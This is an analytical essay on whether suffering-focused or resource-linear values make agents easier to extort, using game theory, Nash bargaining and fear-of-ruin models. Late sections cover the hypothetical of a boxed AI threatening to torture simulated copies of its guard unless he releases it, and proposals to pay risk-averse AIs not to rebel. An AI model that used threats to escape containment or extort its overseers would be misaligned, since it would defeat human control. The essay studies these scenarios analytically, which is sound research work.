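# Are Suffering-Focused and Resource-Linear Values Especially Vulnerable to Extortion?

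## Extortion, value systems and the claim that some are easier targets

Extortion is threatening to make a target worse off than it would otherwise have been unless it gives something up. Lawyers, philosophers and game theorists have written about such threats for decades, and much of their work concerns what a threatener would lose by carrying out a threat and whether anyone should believe it. A smaller body of writing, mostly by people interested in the very long-term future, is about whether some values make the agents who hold them easier to extort.

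Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, give an example in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how groups with different moral views might share the future. One person cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and a rival does not care about it at all. The rival can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless the animal lover hands over resources. A person who cared only about their own house and family would have no reason to comply. The example easily generalises to the claim that agents who care intensely about preventing suffering, or whose values grow in proportion to the resources they control, give threateners more leverage than agents with limited or selfish aims. Leverage here means the largest concession a threatener could extract from a given target with a given threat.

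The example shows that an agent's values determine which threats will work on it, but it does not establish the general claim. The person who cares only about house and family can also be threatened, for instance with having the house burned down. To determine whether some values expose their holders to more threats, or to worse ones, we need a more precise account of extortion and vulnerability.

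### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Extortion is threatening to make a target worse off than it would otherwise have been unless it concedes something, where carrying out the threat does not in itself benefit the threatener. The last condition excludes ordinary competition. A shopkeeper who says "sell me your shop or I will open a cheaper one next door" may profit from opening the second shop whatever the answer. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example that does qualify, in which a business threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a competitor leaves the local market. The paper's definition also requires that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in the threatened action.

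Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first delivered in 1959, pointed out a weakness peculiar to extortion. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes the threat somewhat implausible. If the target refuses, the threatener has already failed to get what it wanted, and punishing the target only adds to the threatener's losses.

Stuart Armstrong lays out the sequence as a small game in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The threatener can leave things alone or make a threat. The target then surrenders or resists, and if it resists, the threatener carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong counts this as extortion under four conditions:

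- Surrender is the threatener's best outcome.
- The target would rather be left alone than surrender.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than backing down, and worse off than never having started.
- An executed threat leaves the target worse off than being left alone.

The last condition separates extortion from hard bargaining. If a haggler carries out a threat to walk away from a sale, the other party is no worse off than before the conversation began.

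In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann, who writes on risks of large-scale suffering, distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing each with what he calls the default option. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, while extortion leaves the target worse off whatever it does, so the target would prefer that the threatener had never appeared. The two look the same if one considers only what happens after the threat, because both sides then do better if the target gives in than if the threatener carries out the threat, just as buyer and seller both do better with a sale than without one.

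Retaliation also harms another agent, and often the retaliator too, but it responds to something harmful or uncooperative that the other agent did first. Baumann thinks people accept retaliation and condemn extortion for the practical reason that a general practice of proportionate retaliation keeps most people safer, while a general practice of extortion makes most people worse off. The boundary is still blurred. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency threatens them with harm unless they do something they would not otherwise have done. This literally fits the definition of extortion, though Baumann notes that one could also read it as a trade that benefits nearly everyone.

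Information blackmail is a further complication because the threatened act may be lawful. Volokh (2012) notes in *US Law* that Americans are generally free to publish embarrassing facts about one another, and often have a constitutional right to do so, yet demanding money for silence can be a crime. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener describes someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but on one family of theories the proposal is illegitimate because it improperly connects the report to the demand. The definition of extortion above applies whether or not the threatened act is lawful. It covers a blackmailer who would have kept quiet had there been nothing to gain, but not a journalist who was going to publish anyway and names a price for holding the story.

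### Why the baseline is hard to fix

Whether an offer is a trade or extortion therefore depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the threat. Suppose a man plays loud music at night and offers to turn it down if his neighbour pays him $10. He might love loud music, or he might dislike it and play it only because he has found that people pay him to stop. Either way, the neighbour chooses between noise and paying $10 for silence. But if payment were impossible, the man would keep playing in the first case and stop in the second, which is why only the first offer is a trade and the second is extortion.

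People next door can't tell whether a neighbour plays loud music because he likes it or because he wants to be paid to stop, and the schemer has every reason to say he likes it. Some cases are mixed. A neighbour might enjoy music at moderate volume and turn it up after learning that the woman next door works early shifts. Another might have started for the money and come to like the noise. Whether his baseline is noise or silence depends on whether we measure it from today or from the day he bought the speakers.

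Kiener traces the modern discussion of this problem in the philosophy of coercion to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick, who separated a statistical baseline, what one would normally expect to happen, from a moral baseline, what morality requires to happen. In his example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day the owner promises to skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does some task. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline but a threat relative to the moral one, because the owner should not be beating or owning anyone. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Later writers criticised both his account of the two baselines and his reliance on the recipient's preference.

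If the owner would have beaten the slave anyway, the proposal counts as an offer under the no-threat baseline. This result is uncomfortable, but it is not a moral verdict, since an offer can be vile. A moral baseline would be worse for comparing value systems because it would require settling what people owe one another before asking who is easy to extort, and the value systems being compared disagree about those obligations.

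Armstrong's examples show how much people can disagree about the default even when they agree on the facts. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was a world in which states may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. In a pay dispute, a union may treat current wages as the default while management treats a profitable company as the default. A photographer who sells compromising pictures back to an adulterous couple looks like a blackmailer. It is less clear whether that label fits a photographer who caught the couple by accident in the background of another shot, or one who spends a suspicious number of afternoons near discreet hotels.

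Moral concern for others makes this ambiguity more common. *Notes to Coercion*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a theory, citing a 1986 article by Gorr, under which Smith's offer to change his television habits for a fee would be coercive merely because Jones disapproves of those habits. Most people would find that verdict odd. But an agent who cares about all suffering is often in Jones's position. It objects to what farmers, armies and careless strangers already do, and any of them could ask to be paid to stop. Many of these proposals would be trades, but some would come from people who started or expanded the harmful activity because they knew someone would pay. The agent will often be unable to tell the difference.

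Legal systems have not solved the problem either. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* observes that existing law covers threats of criminal acts and contracts signed under duress, but does not draw a line that rules out all threats to destroy value, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw. Another footnote adds that the law offers far fewer remedies against threats to withhold a large benefit. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats because they expect a threatener with the same resources to gain more leverage by threatening a specific harm than by threatening to withhold or destroy a comparable good.

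### Alice, Bob and three ratios

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives an example with an undisputed baseline. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Alice and Bob each keep $10,000 if Alice makes no threat or drops it. If Bob pays, Alice has $11,000 and Bob has $9,000. If Bob refuses and Alice presses the button, Alice has $9,500 and Bob has nothing. Baumann derives three ratios from these figures.

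Alice, the threatener, could gain 1,000 (11,000 − 10,000) or lose 500 (10,000 − 9,500), so the ratio of her possible gain to her possible loss is 2. A high ratio makes the attempt attractive to her.

Bob loses 1,000 by conceding (10,000 − 9,000). If he refuses and the threat is carried out, he loses 9,000 more than if he had conceded (9,000 − 0). The ratio of the first loss to the second is about 0.11, and a low ratio makes conceding attractive to him.

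The harm to the target divided by the threatener's own loss is (10,000 − 0) / (10,000 − 9,500), or 10,000 / 500 = 20. A high ratio means Alice can do a lot of damage while losing little herself.

As a rule of thumb, Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second is below 1 and the third is above 1, and thinks one unfavourable ratio is enough to make it fail. Baumann varies the numbers to show why, and in *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own. The table lists all three ratios for each variation.

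| Situation | Threatener's gain ÷ her loss | Cost of conceding ÷ further loss | Harm ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Pressing the button costs Alice $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Pressing the button costs Alice all $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Alice demands only $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| Bob is certain to answer by destroying $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

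A larger demand improves one of the first two ratios for Alice and worsens the other. Bob would hardly hesitate to pay $10, but Alice would be risking $500 for almost nothing. If she demands $9,000, she stands to gain a great deal, but Bob has little reason to pay because paying is nearly as bad for him as the button being pressed.

The first two ratios can also be expressed as probability thresholds. Suppose Alice is committed to pressing the button if Bob refuses, and let p be the chance that he pays. Her threat is worth making if 1,000p is greater than 500(1 − p), which means p must be above one third. In general, p must exceed 1 / (1 + the first ratio). Bob does better to pay if he thinks the chance of Alice pressing the button is above 1,000 / 10,000, or 10 per cent. If she demanded $9,000, that threshold would be 90 per cent. Baumann's cut-offs of 1 therefore correspond to thresholds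 of 50 per cent, both for the chance that Bob pays and for his estimate of the chance that Alice follows through.

The third ratio is less well supported. It appears in neither calculation, and Baumann's example of its importance, in which the button destroys all of Alice's own money, also lowers the first ratio to 0.1, which alone would deter her. A second problem matters more for comparing value systems. The first two ratios each divide one agent's losses or gains by the same agent's, so the unit of measurement cancels out, but the third divides Bob's loss by Alice's. This works when both count in dollars. When one party wants money and the other wants less suffering in the world, there is no common unit, and the ratio can take any value depending on how one scales the two sets of preferences. The third ratio therefore cannot show that a compassionate agent is easier to extort because the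 harm is enormous by its standards. One can instead compare how much of its own resources each agent would give up to prevent the harm.

### The value systems under comparison

A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness or other goods. The extra weight may be modest or amount to absolute priority. Classical utilitarianism weighs suffering and happiness equally, unit for unit, and adds them up across everyone affected.

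Resource-linear value rises in proportion to the resources devoted to it, so the billionth galaxy adds as much as the first. Bounded value has a limit on how good or how bad things can get. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* gives the everyday example of someone for whom the future is about as good as it can get as long as their friends and family live well and nothing abjectly bad happens elsewhere. Self-regarding value is concern only for one's own life, property or group.

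These labels describe different features of an agent, so several can apply to the same one. "Suffering-focused" describes how much weight the agent gives to bads relative to goods, "resource-linear" and "bounded" describe how value changes with scale, and "self-regarding" describes whose interests count. An agent that wants as little suffering as possible, and could prevent the same amount of it with each additional galaxy, is both suffering-focused and resource-linear. A suffering-focused agent could also have bounded values, if it thought that beyond some point more suffering hardly made the world worse. Classical utilitarians are usually resource-linear, since twice the resources can support twice as many happy lives. Bob, who cares only about his own money and values every dollar equally, is both self-regarding and linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that many people may be like him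 in the future, because as people become enormously rich, they may shift towards whichever of their preferences take longest to satisfy, including selfish ones.

One could test the claim by comparing a suffering-focused altruist who has galaxy-sized ambitions with a homeowner who wants a quiet life, but the two differ in how much weight they give to suffering, how much scale matters to them and whom they care about. If the altruist turns out to be easier to extort, the comparison won't show which of these differences was responsible.

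### Three meanings of "vulnerable"

An agent may be vulnerable in the sense that others threaten it more often, which depends on what threateners believe. Baumann assumes that they will look for the target they judge most likely to give in. An agent with exploitable values may therefore escape notice if nobody knows what it values, while one with robust values may attract threats if it seems likely to give in.

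An agent may also be vulnerable in that it concedes more when threatened. Leverage and the second of Baumann's ratios both concern this kind of vulnerability. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the resulting loss when they warn that people with the correct moral view, who may be less willing to make threats themselves, could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

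Finally, an agent may lose more, by its own standards, from the harm done when threats are executed. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small risk of executed threats could remove much of the expected value of a future in which many groups bargain with one another. Forethought's shorter summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that the future could end up worse than nothing unless someone prevents such threats.

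Bob's case shows how easily someone can be vulnerable in some of these three ways but not others. If he always pays, he loses $1,000 each time and never loses the $10,000, but Alice may threaten him again next month. If he has a reputation for refusing, he may receive few threats and will concede nothing, but he can still lose everything he has if a threatener misjudges him or wants to make an example of him. A person could reasonably call either version of Bob the more vulnerable one. Someone who says that suffering-focused agents are "especially vulnerable" might likewise mean that they will attract threats, that they will pay, or that the consequences of not paying will be terrible by their own values. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others.

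### Where the claim comes from

The older theory of threats barely addressed which values are risky to hold. Ellsberg's lecture used a payoff matrix in which the victim could resist or comply and the threatener could accept or punish. Values appeared in the matrix only as numbers, so the analysis was the same whether a number stood for lost territory or for distress at a stranger's pain.

The specific claim appeared in a 2010 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The cryptographer Wei Dai suggested that threats to torture simulated beings could be used to extort an AI that cares about people, but not one that wants only paperclips. Other contributors immediately disputed the contrast. Forum members were also trying to work out what separates extortion from trade, apparently with little success, judging by the title "Countess and Baron attempt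 to define blackmail, fail" in LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* index.

Baumann then took up the subject as part of a wider concern with "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale, because executed threats are one way such suffering could be caused deliberately. In a 2018 piece for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Baumann proposed giving an agent an additional, harmless concern for threateners to target. Jesse Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict followed from the same group in 2019. *Convergence and Compromise* (August 2025) lists only these two works as earlier discussions of threats. In it, Moorhouse and MacAskill connect threats to a broad classification of moral views and find that most of the views they consider are sensitive to executed threats.

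They also say that very little public writing on threats exists because learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely, which makes researchers reluctant to circulate their work. They add that they have not looked into the issue closely, despite its importance. In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published experiments on Baumann's proposal, using 101 scenarios to test whether AI agents respond to a threat against the harmless concern as they would to an ordinary threat. The experiments do not compare how much agents with different values attract threats or concede to them.

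Much of the argument about values and extortion appears in forum comments and short essays whose writers present their conclusions as tentative. People are also reticent about publishing on this topic, so someone who has found a decisive argument that some value systems are easier to extort, or a way to exploit a particular one, may have chosen not to publish it. The lack of a strong public case is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than it would be in a field where people publish what they find.

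## How the shape of a utility function sets the size of a concession

An agent's utility function assigns a value to each level of resources it might hold. How much the agent would give up to avoid a threat depends on how much it values resources near its current level, where a concession would come from, and near the lower level where an executed threat would leave it. Economists call an agent risk-averse if its utility curve flattens as resources grow, so that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

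Threats to destroy what the target already has, such as Alice's threat to wipe out Bob's savings, are the simplest to analyse because the harm can't exceed what the target has. Threats to create new victims have no such limit and need to be analysed separately.

### The largest acceptable concession

Suppose a target holds W units of resources and someone threatens to destroy D of them. Let p be the amount by which conceding lowers the chance of that loss. In the simplest case, the target is safe if it pays and has a chance p of losing D if it refuses. The largest concession x that it would accept makes the two options equally good:

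u(W − x) = (1 − p)·u(W) + p·u(W − D)

The left side is the target's utility after it concedes, and the right side is its expected utility if it refuses. The solution, x, is the threatener's leverage.

Let W be 100 and p be 0.1, and suppose the threat is to destroy 90 units. A linear target values every unit equally, so u(w) = w. If it refuses, it keeps an average of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 units, so it will give up at most 9 to avoid the threat. More generally, a linear target will give up at most p × D. Bob's 10 per cent threshold for paying $1,000 came from the same calculation, solved for the probability instead of the payment.

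A logarithmic target, for which u(w) = ln w, gets the same benefit from every doubling of its resources. It values the gamble of refusing the same as having 100^0.9 × 10^0.1 ≈ 79.4 units for certain. It will therefore give up to about 20.6 units, more than twice as much as the linear target.

A third target wants 10 units and has no use for more. If the threatener destroys 90 units, this target still has everything it wants, so the threat gives it no reason to concede anything.

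The table adds a target whose utility is the square root of its resources, and a threat to destroy all 100 units.

| Target | Utility of w units | Most it would pay to avoid losing 90 | Most it would pay to avoid losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | w | 9 | 10 |
| Square-root | √w | 13.2 | 19 |
| Logarithmic | ln w | 20.6 | Anything short of 100 |
| Satisfied by 10 units | w up to 10, then constant | Nothing | 91 |

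The logarithmic target's odd-looking answer to the second threat arises because ln w falls without limit as w approaches zero. The target would give up as much as 36.9 units to avoid a threat that would leave it with 1 unit, and as much as 60.2 to avoid one that would leave it with a hundredth of a unit. A floor on how bad things can get would stop this escalation, and such floors matter even more when the threat concerns suffering.

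As the linear and logarithmic cases illustrate, a linear target will never pay more than a risk-averse one facing the same threat, as long as paying makes the target safe. Refusing is a gamble that leaves the target with W − pD units on average. A risk-averse target would rather have that average for certain, so it will pay pD, the most a linear target would pay, and somewhat more if it must.

Altruism makes an agent neither easier nor harder to extort with threats of this kind, because the equation does not depend on why the target values its resources. Bob, who cares only about his own money, would pay as much to avoid a given loss as an altruist who could do the same amount of good with every additional dollar.

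### Why the satisfied target gives up more

The bottom row of the table needs more explanation, because the satisfied target pays nothing in one case and nearly everything in the other.

If they refuse a threat to destroy everything, the linear target and the satisfied target can each expect nine-tenths of their original utility (90 out of 100 and 9 out of 10, respectively). Each will therefore give up resources until it has nine-tenths of its utility left. The linear target loses a hundredth of its original utility with each unit, so it stops at 10 units. The satisfied target loses no utility from the first 90 units but a tenth of it from the 91st, so it stops at 91.

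The two targets have lost equally by their own standards, but the threatener has gained nine times as much from the satisfied target. Moorhouse and MacAskill worried that people with the correct moral view could lose most of their resources to extortion. In this example, the target that could lose most of its resources has little use for them.

If the threatener again threatens to destroy everything, with p still at 0.1, the linear target will give up as much as 9 of its remaining 90 units. The satisfied target has only 9 units left, all of which it needs, and will give up as much as 0.9. If both concede the maximum, each keeps 81 per cent of its original utility. Later threats can extract more from the linear target because the satisfied target gives up almost all its resources to the first.

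When the threat is to destroy 90 units, the satisfied target has no reason to prefer refusing to paying, as long as it keeps 10 units. Any payment from 0 to 90 therefore solves the equation. But if there is even a small chance that the threatener will take the payment and destroy 90 units anyway, the target will refuse, because that would leave it with fewer than 10.

A slight liking for extra resources has the opposite effect. Suppose the target's utility is 1 − e^(−w/2), so that 10 units give it 99.3 per cent of its maximum utility. It will give up as many as 85.4 units to avoid the threat to destroy 90. But both the concession and the danger involve less than a tenth of 1 per cent of its maximum utility, so a mild distaste for giving in to threats could be enough to make it refuse.

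For the same reason, someone who wants an easily satisfied agent's surplus resources may not need to threaten it. An agent with 100 units and a use for only 10 should be willing to trade the other 90 for very little of anything else it wants. Such an agent also gives up its surplus readily under threat, but making an offer is usually safer for the person who wants the resources.

### Threats in Nash's bargaining model

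The concession equation assumes that the threatener makes a demand that the target can only accept or refuse, but real targets often haggle. In an early version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) proposed that the solution to a two-party negotiation is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would have without an agreement. He derived this solution both from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiating process.

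*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the theory to situations where the parties can make threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and then they bargain. A threat can therefore improve a party's terms without being carried out.

In the example of Alice and Bob, suppose Alice commits to pressing her button unless they reach a deal. Without a deal, she would have $9,500 and Bob would have nothing. With a deal, they would have $20,000 between them, so agreement saves $10,500. Because each values every dollar equally, Nash's solution splits the saving evenly. Bob keeps $5,250 and pays Alice $4,750.

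This payment is half the difference between the harm to Bob ($10,000) and the cost to Alice ($500). In this model, Alice benefits from threatening Bob only if the harm is greater than the cost. This gives some support to the third ratio in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, harm divided by cost, but only when both parties measure value in the same unit.

The model also assumes that Alice will press the button if the talks fail, which Ellsberg thought a victim had reason to doubt. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, developed Nash's suggestion for choosing among the equilibria of his game. They then applied similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. Enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's single encounter.

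Changing Bob's utility function changes the settlement, even though Alice has the same button. If his utility is the square root of his money, he keeps $3,500 and pays $6,500. If $1,000 satisfies him, he keeps that amount and pays $9,000.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a general version of this result in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it as a comparison between two people who each bargain with the same opponent. If one person is more averse than the other to every possible risk, the opponent gets a better deal from that person. The theorem applies to agreements whose outcomes are certain, such as a fixed division of money.

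*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) reaches a similar result with a simple model in which each player chooses how tough to be. Being tougher gets a player a larger share but always raises the risk that the talks break down. The more risk-averse player ends up with a smaller share.

Rausser and Simon argue that people have read too much into the 1981 theorem. Aversion to risks that include a breakdown or a very bad deal weakens a bargainer, but aversion to risks among good outcomes does not. They show that one bargainer can be more cautious than another about almost every risk and still be tougher, as long as the exceptions include risks of the worst outcomes.

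In a simple division problem, a ceiling on how much a bargainer values weakens her only if it lies below the share she would otherwise have won. Suppose two people divide 100 units, get nothing if they fail to agree, and one of them has linear utility. If the other has square-root utility, she gets about 33 units. If she instead values every unit equally up to 60 and has no use for more, she gets 50, the same as a fully linear bargainer, because she would not have received a 61st unit anyway. If her ceiling is 10 units, she gets only 10.

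### Fear of ruin

A single quantity connects these bargaining results with the concession equation. Kurz and Aumann (1977), in *Power and Taxes*, introduced it in a model of a democracy in which the majority sets taxes but each citizen keeps a basic right that prevents arbitrary expropriation. They called it "fear of ruin". For someone with wealth w, it is

[u(w) − u(0)] / u′(w)

The numerator is the utility the person would lose by losing everything. The denominator, u′(w), is the utility of one more unit of wealth at the current level, which is roughly the utility lost by paying one unit. Fear of ruin is high when losing everything would reduce utility greatly or when paying one unit would barely reduce it.

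In *Fear of Ruin*, Foncel and Treich (2005) ask how much someone would pay for full insurance against a chance p of losing everything. Their equation is the concession equation with D equal to W. When p is small, the largest acceptable payment is approximately p times the fear of ruin. In practice, an extortionist differs from an insurer by creating the danger it offers protection against.

A linear agent's fear of ruin equals its wealth. If it has 100 units and faces a 10 per cent chance of ruin, the formula gives a payment of 10, which is exact. A square-root agent's fear of ruin is twice its wealth, so the formula gives 20, close to the exact answer of 19. The formula fails for the agent satisfied by 10 units. With 100 units, it gains nothing from another, so its fear of ruin is infinite, but it will pay at most 91.

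Foncel and Treich show that an agent with more fear of ruin than another at every level of wealth will also pay more to avoid ruin, whatever its probability. They also explain that a risk-averse person will pay more as their wealth rises, because they have more to lose and each unit paid matters less to them. The satisfied target is an extreme case. Each unit of wealth it gains beyond 100 adds a full unit to the most it would pay to avoid losing everything. With 1,000 units it would pay up to 991, while a linear target would pay up to 100.

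Nash's solution makes the two parties' fear of ruin equal at the point of agreement, a result Foncel and Treich credit to Kurz and Aumann. At each stage, a party can hold out for a little more at the risk of losing everything it has won so far. The party with more fear of ruin is less willing to take that gamble, so it keeps conceding until its share is small enough that both parties are equally reluctant. In the square-root version of Alice and Bob's negotiation, Bob's $3,500 gives him a fear of ruin of $7,000, equal to Alice's $7,000 gain over what she would have if the talks failed.

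A risk-averse agent has at least as much fear of ruin as a linear agent with the same wealth. Rausser and Simon's exceptions therefore do not help a risk-averse bargainer do better than a linear one. They matter when we compare two risk-averse bargainers whose utility curves bend at different levels of wealth.

Fear of ruin can help an agent win some conflicts. Foncel and Treich also consider a contest in which two parties divide their resources between weapons and production, and the loser gets nothing. The party with more fear of ruin spends more on weapons. It is also more likely to win if both parties' remaining resources contribute equally to the prize. An agent that would concede a lot to escape a threat also has good reason to spend heavily on making the threat impossible.

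How much a threatener can collect also depends on the kind of property the target has. Osborne (1984), in *Why Do Some Goods Bear Higher Taxes than Others?*, extended the taxation model to an economy with land and labour. People can respond to the threat of taxation by destroying their own labour time but not their land, so land ends up taxed more heavily. Baumann makes a related point: if Bob had a PhD instead of money, and Alice had a button that annulled it and erased everything he had learned, he might be desperate to stop her but would have nothing to pay her with.

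### Paying a threatener who may not keep the bargain

The result that risk aversion weakens a bargainer has an exception. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) considered agreements that are themselves gambles. If such an agreement could leave a player worse off than no agreement, a more risk-averse player needs better terms to accept it, so risk aversion can be an advantage.

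Paying an extortionist is often a gamble of this kind because the extortionist may take the money and carry out the threat anyway. Suppose the target has 100 units and faces a 20 per cent chance of losing 90 if it refuses to pay, and a 10 per cent chance if it pays. Paying lowers the chance of the loss by ten percentage points, so p is again 0.1.

The linear target still pays up to 9. The square-root target now pays up to 9.5, compared with 13.2 when paying made it safe. The logarithmic target's limit falls from 20.6 to about 7.9, less than the linear target's. If it pays 7.9 and the threatener destroys 90 units anyway, it has only 2.1 left. Each unit is worth far more to it then than when it has 100, so it is reluctant to pay. The satisfied target now has a clear reason to pay nothing, because refusing guarantees that it keeps the 10 units it wants.

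This removes much of the linear target's advantage. The rule that it pays no more than a risk-averse target holds only if the threatener is trustworthy enough for payment to bring safety. A threatener known for keeping bargains can extract much more from a risk-averse target than one who may do the damage anyway. A linear target's payment depends only on how much it reduces the risk, at least when the threatened loss is a fixed number of units that the target could still lose after paying.

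A threatener may also not know the shape of the target's utility function. Osborne studied this uncertainty in a model of bargaining in which each side waits for the other to give way. In his model, greater risk aversion in one player can make the opponent worse off, contrary to Nash's model when outcomes are certain. A player may even want to seem more risk-averse than it is.

### Agents designed to be cheap to satisfy

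Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, which makes them likely to accept large concessions. If the systems turn out to have goals their developers did not intend, the developers can then pay them not to rebel. The essay's main example is an AI whose utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). This AI would choose a 51 per cent chance of $394 over a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe. An AI with linear utility and a 50 per cent chance of taking over would want more than half the universe in return for not rebelling.

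Neither the essay's list of potential problems nor its appendices include extortion. The closest problem listed is that outsiders could outbid the developers. Forethought replies that risk-averse AIs care more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. An AI that expects a 51 per cent chance of receiving $394 from its developers would reject an outsider's offer of everything if the chance of payment were at most 50 per cent.

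That reply does not apply to threats against what the AI already has. By the concession equation, an AI with the essay's utility function and $394 would pay up to $180 to remove a 10 per cent chance of losing it all, while a linear agent would pay up to about $39. The gap widens as the AI's wealth grows. The essay suggests that developers might pay up to thousands of times the minimum, to allow for errors and because AIs may deserve it. An AI that had received a thousand times the minimum, or $394,000, would give up all but about $230 to remove the same risk.

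Even a threat with little credibility could be expensive. If the chance of losing the $394,000 were only one in a thousand, the AI would still give up all but about $691 to avoid that risk, while a linear agent would pay at most $394. The AI gets 99.9 per cent of its maximum utility from the first $691, so protecting that amount from even a small risk matters more to it than keeping the rest.

These figures assume that paying makes the AI safe from the threat and that it has no separate reason to resist threats. They also apply only to threats that would leave it with little or nothing. An AI with $394,000 would hardly care about a threat to destroy half of that money. Still, the AI's willingness to settle for little would also be useful to someone making threats. Forethought treats it as a safety feature because the developers make the offers.

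The essay also considers how such AIs would respond to catastrophes, using the example of an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. To avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips, it would give up a near-certainty of arbitrarily many blue ones. Its utility has an upper limit but no lower limit, so a threatener could gain much more leverage by threatening to produce red paperclips than by threatening the AI's savings.

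### The surplus that a linear target still cares about

Linear value therefore does not by itself make an agent concede more to threats against its holdings, and it often makes the agent concede less. A resource-linear altruist with 100 galaxies would give up at most 10 to remove a 10 per cent chance of losing them all, whereas an agent satisfied by 10 galaxies would give up to 91.

The linear agent is vulnerable in a different way, because it values every unit of its surplus. Someone who can destroy only one of its 100 units can still extract up to a tenth of a unit by making a threat that has a 10 per cent chance of being carried out. The satisfied target can ignore anyone who cannot destroy more than 90 units. Many more people could therefore extort the linear target, even if each of them can extract only a little.

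The satisfied target can also protect itself with fewer resources. If it divides its 100 units among ten separate vaults, a threatener must be able to reach all ten before the target has reason to worry. Dividing the units also protects a linear target from losing everything at once, but each vault still contains a tenth of what it values, so it would give up as much as 1 unit to remove a 10 per cent chance of losing any one of them.

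The three targets differ most when a threatener carries out a threat. If it destroys 90 of the 100 units, the linear target loses 90 per cent of its utility, the square-root target loses about 68 per cent, and the satisfied target loses nothing. If it destroys all 100, all three lose everything. A threatener who can destroy only part of a target's holdings therefore has more reason to threaten the linear target. One who can destroy all of them could extract more from the satisfied target, but might get nearly as much by offering to buy the units that target does not need.

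## Threats to create new victims

If a target cares about suffering wherever it occurs, a threatener can extort it by threatening to hurt others elsewhere. The threatener can even create the victims for that purpose, using only its own resources. The target can protect its savings by guarding them, dividing them among vaults or moving them out of reach, but these measures don't prevent such threats.

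Suppose an altruist has 100 units of resources and can spare one person from agony with each unit. As before, complying lowers the chance of the threatened harm by ten percentage points. Like any linear target, the altruist would give up at most 10 units to avoid losing everything it owns. If the threat is instead to create 200 people who suffer the same agony, refusing adds 20 victims on average, so the altruist would give up as many as 20 units. If the threat is to create 1,000 victims, it would hand over all 100. Losing all its resources would prevent at most 100 rescues, but the number of new victims is limited only by the threatener's resources. A self-regarding agent with the same 100 units would give up nothing to protect the new victims.

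### Paperclips and hostages

Wei Dai's 2010 comment replied to Stuart Armstrong's puzzle "The AI in a box boxes you". In the puzzle, an AI locked inside a computer can communicate with its guard only through a text terminal. It threatens to create several million conscious copies of the guard and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. Dai contrasted an AI with humane values, which is vulnerable to such threats, with a "paperclip maximizer", whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence.

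In Dai's baseline, each side pursues its own goals without trying to influence the other. He argued that the paperclip maximizer could push the humane AI much further below this baseline than the humane AI could push the maximizer. He compared the situation to a standoff in which one side holds 100 hostages and the other holds 1.

One contributor replied that anyone can threaten a paperclip maximizer with fewer paperclips. A stationery company could do so by threatening to close a profitable paperclip factory, but someone who has never made paperclips has no production to cut. The thread also contains doubts about whether "doing nothing" deserves special status as a baseline, and Dai admitted he had not worked out whether he could define it rigorously.

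Another contributor suggested threatening to melt paperclips. A threat to melt those the paperclip maximizer already has would be an ordinary threat against its holdings. But if a threatener makes new paperclips and then melts them, the maximizer ends up with as many as it had before. To harm it, the threatener would have to invade the maximizer's territory, whereas the maximizer can torture simulated people in its own territory. A contributor posting in character as a paperclip maximizer objected that dismissing the loss of the new paperclips was like telling humans not to worry about experiments on babies because someone had bred the babies for that purpose.

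Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the AI values. If it cares only about how many paperclips exist at the end of time, making and melting one doesn't matter to it. If it values every second that a paperclip exists, it benefits from the new paperclips even if the threatener later melts them. It might even pretend to panic and make small concessions to encourage the threatener to make many more. But if it thinks that melting a paperclip is worse than never having made it, a threatener can create victims for it as easily as for a humane AI.

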